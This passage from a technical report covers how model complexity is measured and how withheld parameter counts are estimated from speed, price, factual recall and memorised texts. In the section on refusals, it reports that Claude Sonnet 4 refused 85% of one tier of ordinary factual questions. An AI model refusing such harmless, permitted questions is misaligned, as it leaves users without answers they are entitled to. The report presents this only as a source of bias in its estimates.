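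Johannsen and Wilson also disagree about the role of the training algorithm. Johannsen attributes good generalization partly to the randomness of training on small batches of examples, and reports a test accuracy of 32.7% without it, against 85.5% with it. But the run without small batches used a tenth of the images and reached 36.7% accuracy on its training data, so it gives little evidence about which perfect fit a training method would reach. Wilson cites experiments in which large networks trained on all the data at once generalized nearly as well as those trained on small batches.

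Wilson has the stronger case on double descent, because it occurs in linear models, where the whole curve can be calculated. He acknowledges that researchers still don't know why larger neural networks seem to favour simpler solutions.

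## Complexity measures that replace the raw count

The raw count treats every parameter as equally free to fit the data. In practice, the data only partly determine many parameters, because a penalty restrains them or there are too few data points to fix their values. Several newer measures account for this and give more information about a trained model than the raw count does, but none can be calculated from a published architecture alone.

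### Effective parameters

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The inputs can be recombined into independent directions, each with a strength d that increases with how much the data vary along it. Ordinary least squares fits one weight per direction. The penalty multiplies that weight by d/(d + λ), which barely changes the weights in strong directions and shrinks those in weak directions almost to zero.

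Statisticians count each direction as that fraction of a parameter and add up the fractions. With strengths of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, a four-parameter model has these effective counts:

| Strength d | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Effective parameters | 4 | 2.49 | 1.51 |

The "effective parameter count" of a sparse model, described earlier, is a different quantity.

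### The curvature of the loss

Maddox and colleagues extended the formula to neural networks by replacing the strength of each direction with the curvature of the training loss in that direction. The data have largely determined the parameters in directions where a small change makes the loss rise steeply, and have left them undetermined in directions where the loss stays flat. The effective dimensionality is the sum of c/(c + z) over all directions, where c is the curvature in each direction and z is a positive constant.

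They tested this interpretation on a classifier with 2,181 parameters and 1,000 training points. Moving the parameters by about 10, half the length of the parameter vector, within the 500 flattest directions left the label of every point unchanged, but moving them by only 0.1 in the three steepest directions changed the classifier substantially.

In a larger experiment, they trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The test loss showed double descent. Once the networks were large enough to fit the training data closely, effective dimensionality followed the test loss, even though it was calculated from training data alone. Beyond the peak, wider networks had more parameters but a lower effective dimensionality.

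In another experiment that varied both width and depth, networks with equal parameter counts had different test losses. Wide, shallow networks tended to overfit and had a high effective dimensionality, while deeper ones overfit less and had a lower effective dimensionality.

Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimensionality correlated with test loss at 0.94 in the first experiment and 0.93 in the second. The logarithm of the path-norm, a measure based on the size of the weights, did about as well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, but Maddox and colleagues consider it more sensitive to experimental details.

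Effective dimensionality is useful only for comparing models that fit their training data about equally well. A network that ignores its inputs can have a flat loss surface and a low effective dimensionality, yet predict badly.

The models must also express their parameters in the same way. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But it divides the curvature along the incoming weights by 100 and multiplies the curvature along the outgoing weights by 100, which can change the effective dimensionality.

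Calculating every curvature is impractical for a large network, so Maddox and colleagues used 100 of the leading ones for the networks of varying width. Each contributes at most 1, so the estimate can't exceed 100. They argue that the remaining curvatures are mostly close to zero and add little.

### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth and colleagues re-examined the double descent that Belkin and colleagues had found in methods other than neural networks. One of these methods was the decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups called leaves and predicts the average training label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues had enlarged a single tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging more and more trees.

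When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, neither produced double descent. Adding leaves made the test error follow a U-shape or fall and level off, while adding trees only made it fall and level off. The second descent began exactly where the original experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier moved or removed the peak. They found the same in boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. There the experiment had switched from adding trees in sequence to averaging separate models.

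Adding features to a linear regression stops adding fitted weights once there are more features than data points, n. Beyond that point, choosing the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly is equivalent to condensing the features into n combinations and fitting one weight to each, and further features improve the combinations. Varying the number of combinations gave a U-shaped error curve, while adding features with the number of combinations fixed only reduced the error.

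Curth and colleagues put all three methods on one scale by writing each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels. Their effective parameter count is the number of training examples times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. With 10,000 training examples, a method that averages the labels of the five nearest examples gives each a weight of 1/5. The squared weights add up to 1/5, so the count is 2,000. Copying the single nearest label gives a count of 10,000, and averaging all the labels gives 1.

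This count can differ between training inputs and new ones. For the earlier regression example with 40 data points and 100 relevant features, the definition gives these average values:

| Features used | Count on training inputs | Count on new inputs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 30 | 133 | 3.21 |
| 50 | 40 | 178 | 3.04 |
| 60 | 40 | 84 | 1.57 |
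| 80 | 40 | 41 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 0.67 |

On training inputs, the count stops at 40, because each prediction then reproduces its own label. On new inputs, the count and the error both peak around the interpolation threshold and then fall. But the count alone does not determine the error. The models with 20 and 80 features have almost the same count on new inputs, but the larger one has about half the error because it leaves out fewer relevant features.

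In the experiments with trees, boosting and regression on MNIST images, the count on new inputs likewise never rose past the switch. Plotting test error against this count turned the double descent curves back into U-shapes. Among boosted models that fitted their training data almost perfectly, the one with the lowest count on new inputs also had the lowest test error. The count could therefore help in choosing between models, since calculating it doesn't require labels for the new inputs.

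Curth and colleagues also found that the curvature measure can't explain the second descent in regression without a penalty. Applying it there means shrinking z towards zero, so the formula counts every direction with any curvature at all, and past the threshold that count stays at n.

### Extension to neural networks

Curth and colleagues left neural networks to later work because a network's predictions are not an explicit weighted sum of training labels. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) approximates such a sum by treating the effect of each small training step as linear and adding up the steps. The resulting prediction is a weighted sum of the labels plus a term for the network's random starting point.

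They applied this to networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs. As the networks grew wider, the count on training images kept rising, but the count on test images fell past the interpolation threshold. The two counts also diverged during grokking, when a network's performance on new data keeps improving long after it has fitted its training data.

These results extend the finding of a falling count to small networks, but they don't establish that deep double descent comes from two separate ways of adding parameters. The method requires small training steps, and the published derivation of the count covers only networks with a single output and a squared-error loss. The method also needs gradients for every training and test example at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues expect to take too much computation for extremely large networks.

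### A two-parameter counterexample

Effective parameter counts can also be misleading. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2017) examined a widely used definition that sums the covariance between each observation and its fitted value, then divides by the noise variance. This measures how closely the fit follows the noise. It equals the number of parameters for ordinary linear regression and the sum of d/(d + λ) for ridge regression.

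Restricting a model can increase its degrees of freedom. In one example with two observations, a full model with two parameters fits both exactly and has two degrees of freedom. A more restricted method fits only one observation and predicts zero for the other, choosing whichever fit gives the smaller error. This method can have far more than two degrees of freedom, although one would naturally expect between one and two.

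Suppose both true values are 10,000 and the noise has a variance of 1. The method keeps the larger observation and replaces the other with zero. Tiny differences in noise decide which is larger, so they can move each prediction by about 10,000. In 100,000 simulations, the estimate was about 5,630 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom grow in proportion to the true values, without limit.

This number correctly measures how much the training error understates the error on new observations of the same quantities. But it is a poor measure of complexity, because the restricted method can produce only some of the fits available to the full model. Janson and colleagues also found the problem in a more ordinary setting, with 50 observations and 15 variables. Choosing the best subset of variables had more than 15 degrees of freedom for several subset sizes, although they tried a few datasets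 before finding one with a strong effect.

The effective parameter count of ridge regression can't exceed its actual number of parameters, but the count computed on new inputs can, as when 30 features count as 133. The count on new inputs is therefore better understood as a measure of sensitivity to noise than as the number of patterns the model has learned.

### Description length

Description length measures complexity in bits. A simple version adds the bits needed to specify a model to the bits needed to specify the data using that model. Storing every weight in full would greatly overstate the bits needed for the model, because many different weights would work equally well.

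Prequential coding transmits a dataset's labels without sending the model's weights. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training images and agree on an architecture and a training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in order, encoding each with a model trained on the earlier ones. A label to which that model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The receiver decodes the label, then trains the same model that the sender will use to encode the next one.

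*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied this to MNIST. Sending 60,000 labels from ten equally likely classes without a model takes about 199,000 bits. The best network needed 4,100, about 2% as many, and classified 99.5% of test images correctly. Random labels would not compress, since earlier labels contain no information about later ones. Description length therefore distinguishes the true labels from the random ones in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues.

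To estimate the model's own share, one subtracts the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the difference as the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls it the regret of the code. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 bits per token over 1,000 tokens and then stays there, the model's description length is 1,000 bits, regardless of how many parameters it has.

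The corrected Chinchilla formula gives rough description lengths of about 33 billion bits for the language model Gopher and 88 billion for Chinchilla, or 0.1 and 1.3 bits per parameter. Gopher is the larger model, but its description length is less than half of Chinchilla's because it was trained on much less data. This calculation can't show any effect of model size, since the formula's size term stays the same throughout training and cancels out.

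An exact prequential code requires retraining the model from scratch for every new example, so researchers usually retrain after each large block of data instead. With ten equal blocks and one pass through the data each time, the ten runs together take 5.5 times the compute of a single run on all the data.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which different parameter values can produce the same predictions. Its measure of complexity is the learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to describe a single trained network, whereas VC dimension describes everything an architecture could fit.

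The learning coefficient, written here as λ, measures how quickly good parameter settings become scarce as the allowed loss falls. Near a trained model, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum occupy a volume that, in the simplest case, shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. In a regular model, where the data determine every parameter, λ is half the parameter count.

Two losses with two parameters each show the difference. For w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, and halving ε halves the area of good settings. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and halving ε reduces the area by 16%. By this measure, the second model is as complex as a regular model with half a parameter. The curvature formula would give it an effective dimensionality of zero, because its loss has no curvature at the origin in any direction.

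Exact coefficients are known for only a few types of model. For others, Lau and colleagues sample parameter settings around the trained weights, measure the average rise in loss, and multiply it by n/ln n, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives a coefficient of about 46. Each sample takes roughly as much compute as one training step.

Estimates of the coefficient matched the known values for networks of up to 100 million parameters that had no nonlinear functions. In an image network of fixed size, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) lowered the coefficient and raised test accuracy. Most of these runs reached zero training loss, so neither training loss nor parameter count could have distinguished them.

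True values for such networks are unknown, so only comparisons between similar models are informative. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) states that the sampling method is not guaranteed to converge and can take substantial resources to calibrate. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler's settings had to be tuned to get numerically stable estimates.

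The coefficient is also closely related to description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that it appears in the length of a suitable two-part code. In experiments on Pythia, a family of language models, estimates of the coefficient correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed, for example by storing their weights in fewer bits.

### Epiplexity

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proposed epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited compute can extract from a dataset. They take the program that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it, among all programs that run within a given time. The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the encoding bits represent what looks random to a learner with that much compute.

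No one can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search neural networks, choosing the model size and amount of training data that give the shortest total code for each compute budget. A quick estimate uses the area under the loss curve. A more rigorous estimate, which typically takes 2 to 10 times as long, encodes a training run in which a student model learns from text that a teacher model generates. The quick estimate is usually several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

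They tested the measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1 according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. All three rules are equally short to write down, but the results differed greatly:

- **Rule 15** produces repetitive patterns, which the models learned quickly. Epiplexity and apparent randomness were both low.
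- **Rule 30** produces patterns that the models could not learn to predict. Apparent randomness was high, but there was almost no epiplexity.
- **Rule 54** produces complex patterns that the models could partly predict. They kept improving with more compute, and epiplexity was high.

Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Chess records had higher epiplexity when the final position came before the moves rather than after them, but only with enough compute. Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity correlates with how well training carries over to different kinds of data, but say it doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. They present it as a way to choose data for a given compute budget, so it isn't a direct substitute for parameter count.

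### Why historical datasets still use the raw count

Anyone compiling a historical dataset would have to obtain the following for each system:

| Measure | Trained weights | Data | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw parameter count | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Effective dimensionality | Final weights | Training data | Not needed |
| Count on new inputs, for a network | Weights at every step | Training and new inputs | Full record |
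| Description length, quick estimate | Not needed | Not needed | Loss on data not yet used in training |
| Learning coefficient | Final weights | Training data | Not needed |
| Epiplexity | Not needed | The dataset | New training runs |

The papers behind the 2021 dataset rarely come with the weights, the complete data or a full record of training. Rebuilding the systems would require the original data, and even then the new models could differ in complexity from the originals. Open-weight models solve only part of the problem, because developers can release weights without the training data.

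Even with all this information, these measures would not provide a single scale from 1952 to the present. Effective dimensionality can be compared only between models with similar training losses and the same parameterization, and description length depends on the data being described. A translation system and a chess program could have equal description lengths without being equally complex in any sense useful for tracking progress.

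The quick estimate of description length would be the easiest measure to add for new language models. If a developer trained a model in a single pass through its data and published the full loss curve, readers could calculate the area without access to the weights or the text.

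## Estimating counts that developers withhold

The 2021 authors chose parameter count partly because it was easy to find, but developers now withhold it for many of the most capable models. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers offered 45 of the index's 95 notable models from 2025 through an API, which lets other programs send prompts and receive answers without access to the weights. Researchers can still estimate the size of such a model from its speed, price or factual knowledge.

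### Whether the plateau is real

Stanford HAI finds that reported parameter counts stayed near 1 trillion for three years while training compute kept rising. It adds that the missing counts probably make growth look slower than it was.

The set of developers reporting parameter counts also changed. The largest open-weight models more than tripled in size between March 2024 and mid-2025, when Kimi K2 passed 1 trillion parameters. Meanwhile, companies that had already built models that large stopped reporting their counts. A chart of reported counts can therefore look flat even if every developer's models are growing.

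Rising compute doesn't show that parameter counts have risen, because developers can use more compute without adding parameters. Training compute rose more than sevenfold between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B through extra training data alone. Compute estimates also become less reliable when developers withhold the parameter count, because analysts can't use the formula 6ND without it. Stanford HAI notes that Epoch AI sometimes has to infer compute from benchmark scores.

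Reported counts have risen since the index took its data in February 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Unlike most developers of closed models, Elon Musk's company xAI has announced the sizes of several models. *Musk's Big AI Week* (Tech Times, 2026) gives xAI's figure of 1.5 trillion for Grok V9-Medium, about three times the size of xAI's production model at the time. In July, according to tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*, Musk gave 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.6 and 2.1 trillion for Grok 4.7. Outsiders can't verify these numbers without the weights.

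The plateau is therefore at least partly due to which developers still report parameter counts. Researchers need estimates to find out how the size of other models has changed.

### Estimates from speed and price

To generate a token, chips have to read from memory every parameter the model uses for it. A group of chips that can read 40 trillion bytes per second can read a dense model with 200 billion one-byte parameters 200 times per second, which limits each user to about 200 tokens per second. For a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the limit is about 22 tokens per second. Developers can raise these limits with more chips, lower precision or methods that produce several tokens per reading, but a fast, cheap model is still more likely to be small.

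In December 2024, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used this reasoning to estimate the size of two closed models from these figures:

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens, and GPT-4o cost about $10. To estimate GPT-4o's size from its price, Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate how fast and how cheaply H200 chips, at $3 per hour each, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. At GPT-4o's price, each chip has to generate 83 tokens per second to cover its hourly cost. If OpenAI charges three times its chip costs, each chip has to generate 250 tokens per second, which requires a smaller model. The size estimate therefore depends on the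 assumed profit margin.

Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size at release, so he used the widely cited figure of 1.8 trillion parameters, which put GPT-4o at around 200 billion. He warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. He guessed 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o.

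If these estimates are right, the largest closed models shrank by almost a factor of ten after GPT-4, while reported counts stayed level. Besides the demand for cheaper answers, Erdil suggested that developers were training small models to imitate larger ones (distillation) and wanted faster models that could write long chains of reasoning before answering. He expected the decline to end, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Without published counts, nobody can be certain whether they did.

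Later models have exposed another weakness in the method. Speed and price depend more on active parameters than on total parameters, so comparing GPT-4o with scaled-down versions of GPT-4 works best if both use a similar share of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 3%, and a model that sparse can be cheap to run even if its total is very large.

Second, speed depends on the design of the attention layers. Erdil treated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's steady speed on long texts as evidence about its size. In September 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* found that the delay before the first token grew with the square of the text's length for two GPT-5.6 models but almost linearly for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Two models of the same size could therefore differ greatly in speed on long texts.

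### Estimates from factual recall

A model's knowledge is evidence of its parameter count that doesn't depend on its chips or price. Researchers have measured how much information parameters can store by training models on data with known information content. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by Allen-Zhu and Li, put the limit at about 2 bits per parameter, and Morris and colleagues later put it at about 3.6.

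A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to store, since there are roughly 2⁹ possibilities. A model that stored a billion unrelated founding years would need at least 2.5 billion parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 4.5 billion at 2 bits. Better training can't remove this requirement, because arbitrary dates don't follow from other facts.

Nobody can ask a model about every fact. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li of the company Pine AI instead asks 1,400 questions and compares the results with those of models whose size is known. The method has four steps:

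1. Li collected questions from the Wikidata database, records of computer science researchers, GPT-5 and other sources, and removed those that a model could answer by calculation.
2. Six models, from 0.5 billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if a 235-billion-parameter model answers it correctly and a 32-billion-parameter model does not. None of the six could answer those in the seventh.
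3. Another language model marked the answers. Each tested model's score is its average accuracy across the tiers.
4. Li fitted a line relating the scores of 93 open-weight models to the logarithm of their total parameter counts.

The first tier includes the capital of Norway, and the seventh asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). In the July 2026 revision, which leaves out 89 faulty or ambiguous questions, the fitted line is:

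score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the parameter count in billions and the score is a percentage. Solving for N gives an estimate of a closed model's size. A score of 70% gives about 760 billion parameters, and a score of 75% gives about twice as many, so small errors in the score change the estimate substantially.

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). This figure overstates the method's precision, because the 93 models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a factor of about 12,000. Li also left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% band extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. Some errors were much larger. The method put Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters and the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at 18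 billion.

### Recall, total size and time

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in recall scores and active size for 41%. The difference makes sense if a model spreads facts across all its experts, including those it doesn't use on a given token.

The difference is probably smaller than those percentages suggest. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, point out that most of the models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and that a narrow range lowers R². In the first version of the data, total size was still a modestly better predictor, with a median error of a factor of 1.49, compared with 1.69 for active size.

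Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month after accounting for size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If the densing law applied to factual recall, they would have risen by about 1.29 points a month. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by 1.99 points a month at a given size.

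Sturgeon and Chan repeated the analysis with corrections for the developer and model family, and again found no sign of the rapid improvement that the densing law predicts. They add that the law was never meant to cover factual recall, so the result limits its scope but does not refute it.

The data do not rule out slow improvement. At the upper end of Li's interval, scores would rise by about 4 points per year, the same gain as making a model 1.8 times larger. The corresponding factor implied by the densing law is about 11 per year. A calibration line based on recall scores should therefore stay usable for new models much longer than one based on reasoning scores, but it will still need updating.

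### How far the estimates can move

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan traced much of this figure to a scoring rule. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, and the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess wrongly more often, so raising negative scores to zero helped them the most and flattened the line. On a flatter line, each additional point corresponds to a larger increase in size, which inflated the estimates for the highest-scoring models.

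Sturgeon and Chan also found 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, mostly about researchers who share a name with someone else. Removing these questions and the zero floor cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. They regard the change as evidence that the method is unreliable, and do not endorse the lower figure. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. The July revision dropped the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant.

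| Model | Li, April | Sturgeon and Chan | Li, July | 90% band, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.2–2.4 trillion |
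| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 0.2–2.5 trillion |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.2–2.2 trillion |

The bands don't include uncertainty about the scoring rule. As Li raised the penalty for a wrong answer from zero to two points, the estimate for GPT-4.1 fell from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion parameters, while the one for Claude Opus 4.7 without written reasoning rose from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion. R² for the open-weight models stayed between 0.91 and 0.94, so a good fit to them can't establish which rule is right for closed models. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to tune, although a small penalty fits slightly better.

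Refusals cause the clearest bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which on the fitted line would make the older model about 22 times larger. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of fifth-tier questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. The scoring counts a refusal as missing knowledge, so the estimate for a model that often refuses is better read as a lower bound. The estimate also depends on whether a model writes out its reasoning. This raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12 with no change in its weights.

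Training data can bias the estimates in either direction. For 78 of the Wikidata questions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.77 with views of the relevant English Wikipedia page, probably because popular subjects appear more often in training text. A model trained on more text about obscure subjects can therefore look larger than it is. Questions about computer science researchers make up 43% of the three hardest tiers, which favours models trained on many academic papers.

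A model may also have room for facts that it never learned. GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 and 390 billion parameters on the fitted line. GPT-4 is therefore 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o by this measure, but nine times as large by Erdil's estimates. The two ratios may differ because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on less text per parameter and left much of its capacity unused. Each method's error range is also wide enough to account for part of the difference.

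The questions favour the models used to sort them into tiers. The sixth tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, so that model's high score there is partly a result of how the questions were selected. Li therefore leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the main estimates. The fitted line is also poorly tested at the sizes of most interest, because the largest models used to calibrate it are DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the Kimi models, with about 1 trillion.

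xAI's announcements allow a rough check on closed models. gentic.news' *Grok 4.20 at 0.5T Params, 1.5T Model in 5 Weeks* (2026) gives 500 billion parameters for Grok 4.20, for which Li's July estimate is 689 billion. Stanford HAI describes a 32-billion-parameter model as nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4, which implies a little under 2.9 trillion parameters. Li's estimate for Grok 4 is 2.0 trillion. Both are within a factor of 1.5, but they are two models from one developer that refuses relatively little, so they don't test the method where it is weakest.

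### Lower bounds from memorised texts

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tests models on well-known texts rather than obscure facts. The 37 texts include *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. Each model is given 4 to 24 consecutive words from a text and has to supply the next one. Almost every developer's training data contain these texts, so differences in accuracy should depend mainly on how much a model can memorise.

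Nikolić combined each model's results into a single index and fitted a curve relating it to size for 19 dense models. The curve had an R² of 0.95, and when he left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the actual size. He therefore halved the estimate for an undisclosed model to get a lower bound. For a second lower bound, he took the size of the largest dense model that the undisclosed model clearly beat. He used the higher of the two bounds as the final figure.

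Nikolić reports that this lower bound never exceeded the true total for 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, but his size for one of them is wrong. He lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 × 22 billion. The experts share the model's other layers, so the true total is about 141 billion, which is less than the bound of 151 billion. For the other 15 models, the bound was between 11% and 60% of the total. Before halving, the estimate for WizardLM-2 8x22B was 302 billion, more than twice its true size. Nikolić's argument that a sparse model can't appear larger than a dense one of the same total size fails for this model, so the bounds are only rules of thumb.

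The bounds for closed models include 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o bound is compatible with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also have bounds of 111 billion, which is the size of Command A, one of the dense models used for comparison. MiMo-V2-Pro has 1 trillion parameters but received the same bound, so the evidence doesn't support Nikolić's inference that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models.

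Nikolić's method also assumes that developers trained on the texts to a similar extent. He supports this with his finding that models largely agree on which texts are easier to complete, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for four obscure texts. But a developer who repeated all the famous books more often would raise accuracy on all of them, making the model look larger without changing their order much. Training a model not to recite books would make it look smaller.

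The bounds are most useful for detecting errors in other estimates. Li's line gives Claude Sonnet 4 about 49 billion parameters, far below Nikolić's lower bound of 405 billion. This gap supports the view that refusals hid much of the model's knowledge. Li's July scores also imply that Anthropic's smaller model Haiku 4.5 is almost two thirds smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Nikolić's lower bound rises from 35 billion for the older model to 49 billion for the newer one. For GPT-4.1, Li's estimate of 2.2 trillion is 20 times Nikolić's bound. The two are consistent, but they leave a very wide range of possible sizes.

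Anyone adding such estimates to a dataset should record the method, date and range, and keep the estimates separate from published counts when fitting trends. Li's 90% band of 3.2 times in either direction is slightly too wide for Epoch AI's "Confident" grade. Because the scoring rule matters so much, the "Likely" grade, which allows a factor of ten, is more realistic. Li suggests narrowing the range by combining recall with serving costs. For a mixture-of-experts model, that would require an assumption about sparsity, because recall is mainly evidence of the total parameter count, while serving costs are mainly evidence of the active count.

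## Choosing between parameters, compute and capability scores

Parameter count, training compute and capability scores suit different purposes. Parameter count shows how much memory a model needs and roughly how many facts it can store. Training compute shows how many resources the developer put into training the model, and capability scores show how well it does on tests. The three can change independently. Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have about the same number of parameters, but Llama 3.3 scores 14 points higher on a capability index from Epoch AI. That is nearly as large as the gap between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B.

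### The move from parameters to compute

Sevilla and Villalobos soon made training compute their main measure. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), published in February 2022, eight months after the parameter counts, analysed the compute used to train 123 notable systems. It named compute, data and algorithms, but not parameter count, as the fundamental factors in progress, and chose compute as the "most readily quantified" of the three.

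The team divided the history of machine learning into three overlapping trends:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time of compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022, regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022, large scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

Parameter counts don't show the faster growth in compute from about 2010. According to the 2021 article, they doubled every 18 to 24 months until at least 2016. Over six years, these rates multiply parameters by 8 to 16 and compute by about 6,300, so tracking only parameters would have missed most of the growth in resources.

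Compute trends also depend on how the analyst groups the systems. Earlier studies had found doubling times of 3.4 months for 2012–2018 and more than two years for 2018–2020. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one trend where there were two, one of them for large-scale systems. But they first picked out the large-scale systems by intuition, only later justified the choice with a statistical cutoff, and say they are not confident in the distinction. Across all 79 systems from 2016 to 2022, publication date accounts for 33% of the variation in compute, only slightly more than the 31% that Villalobos and colleagues found for parameter counts since 2018.

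Epoch AI's database now counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released, which applies to 138 of the 3,731 entries. Epoch AI earlier described the cutoff as the top ten, so anyone comparing lists of frontier models should check which rule was used. A separate "large-scale" label has a fixed threshold of 10²³ operations. The database has no equivalent label based on parameter count.

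### Errors in compute estimates

A ranking by compute is only as accurate as the estimates it uses, and developers of the leading models rarely publish the figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models had typically been too high. He reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Overestimating one developer's compute can also push other developers' models out of the top five.

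Vladimir Nesov, an outside analyst, revised his figures in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. After Kaplan's article, he suggested about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each. By the usual formula, C ≈ 6ND, those assumptions give about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Nesov had to change his estimates of the model's size, its data and the efficiency of the chips together, because an outsider knows none of them. The disclosure gives only an upper limit on compute, so many other combinations would fit it.

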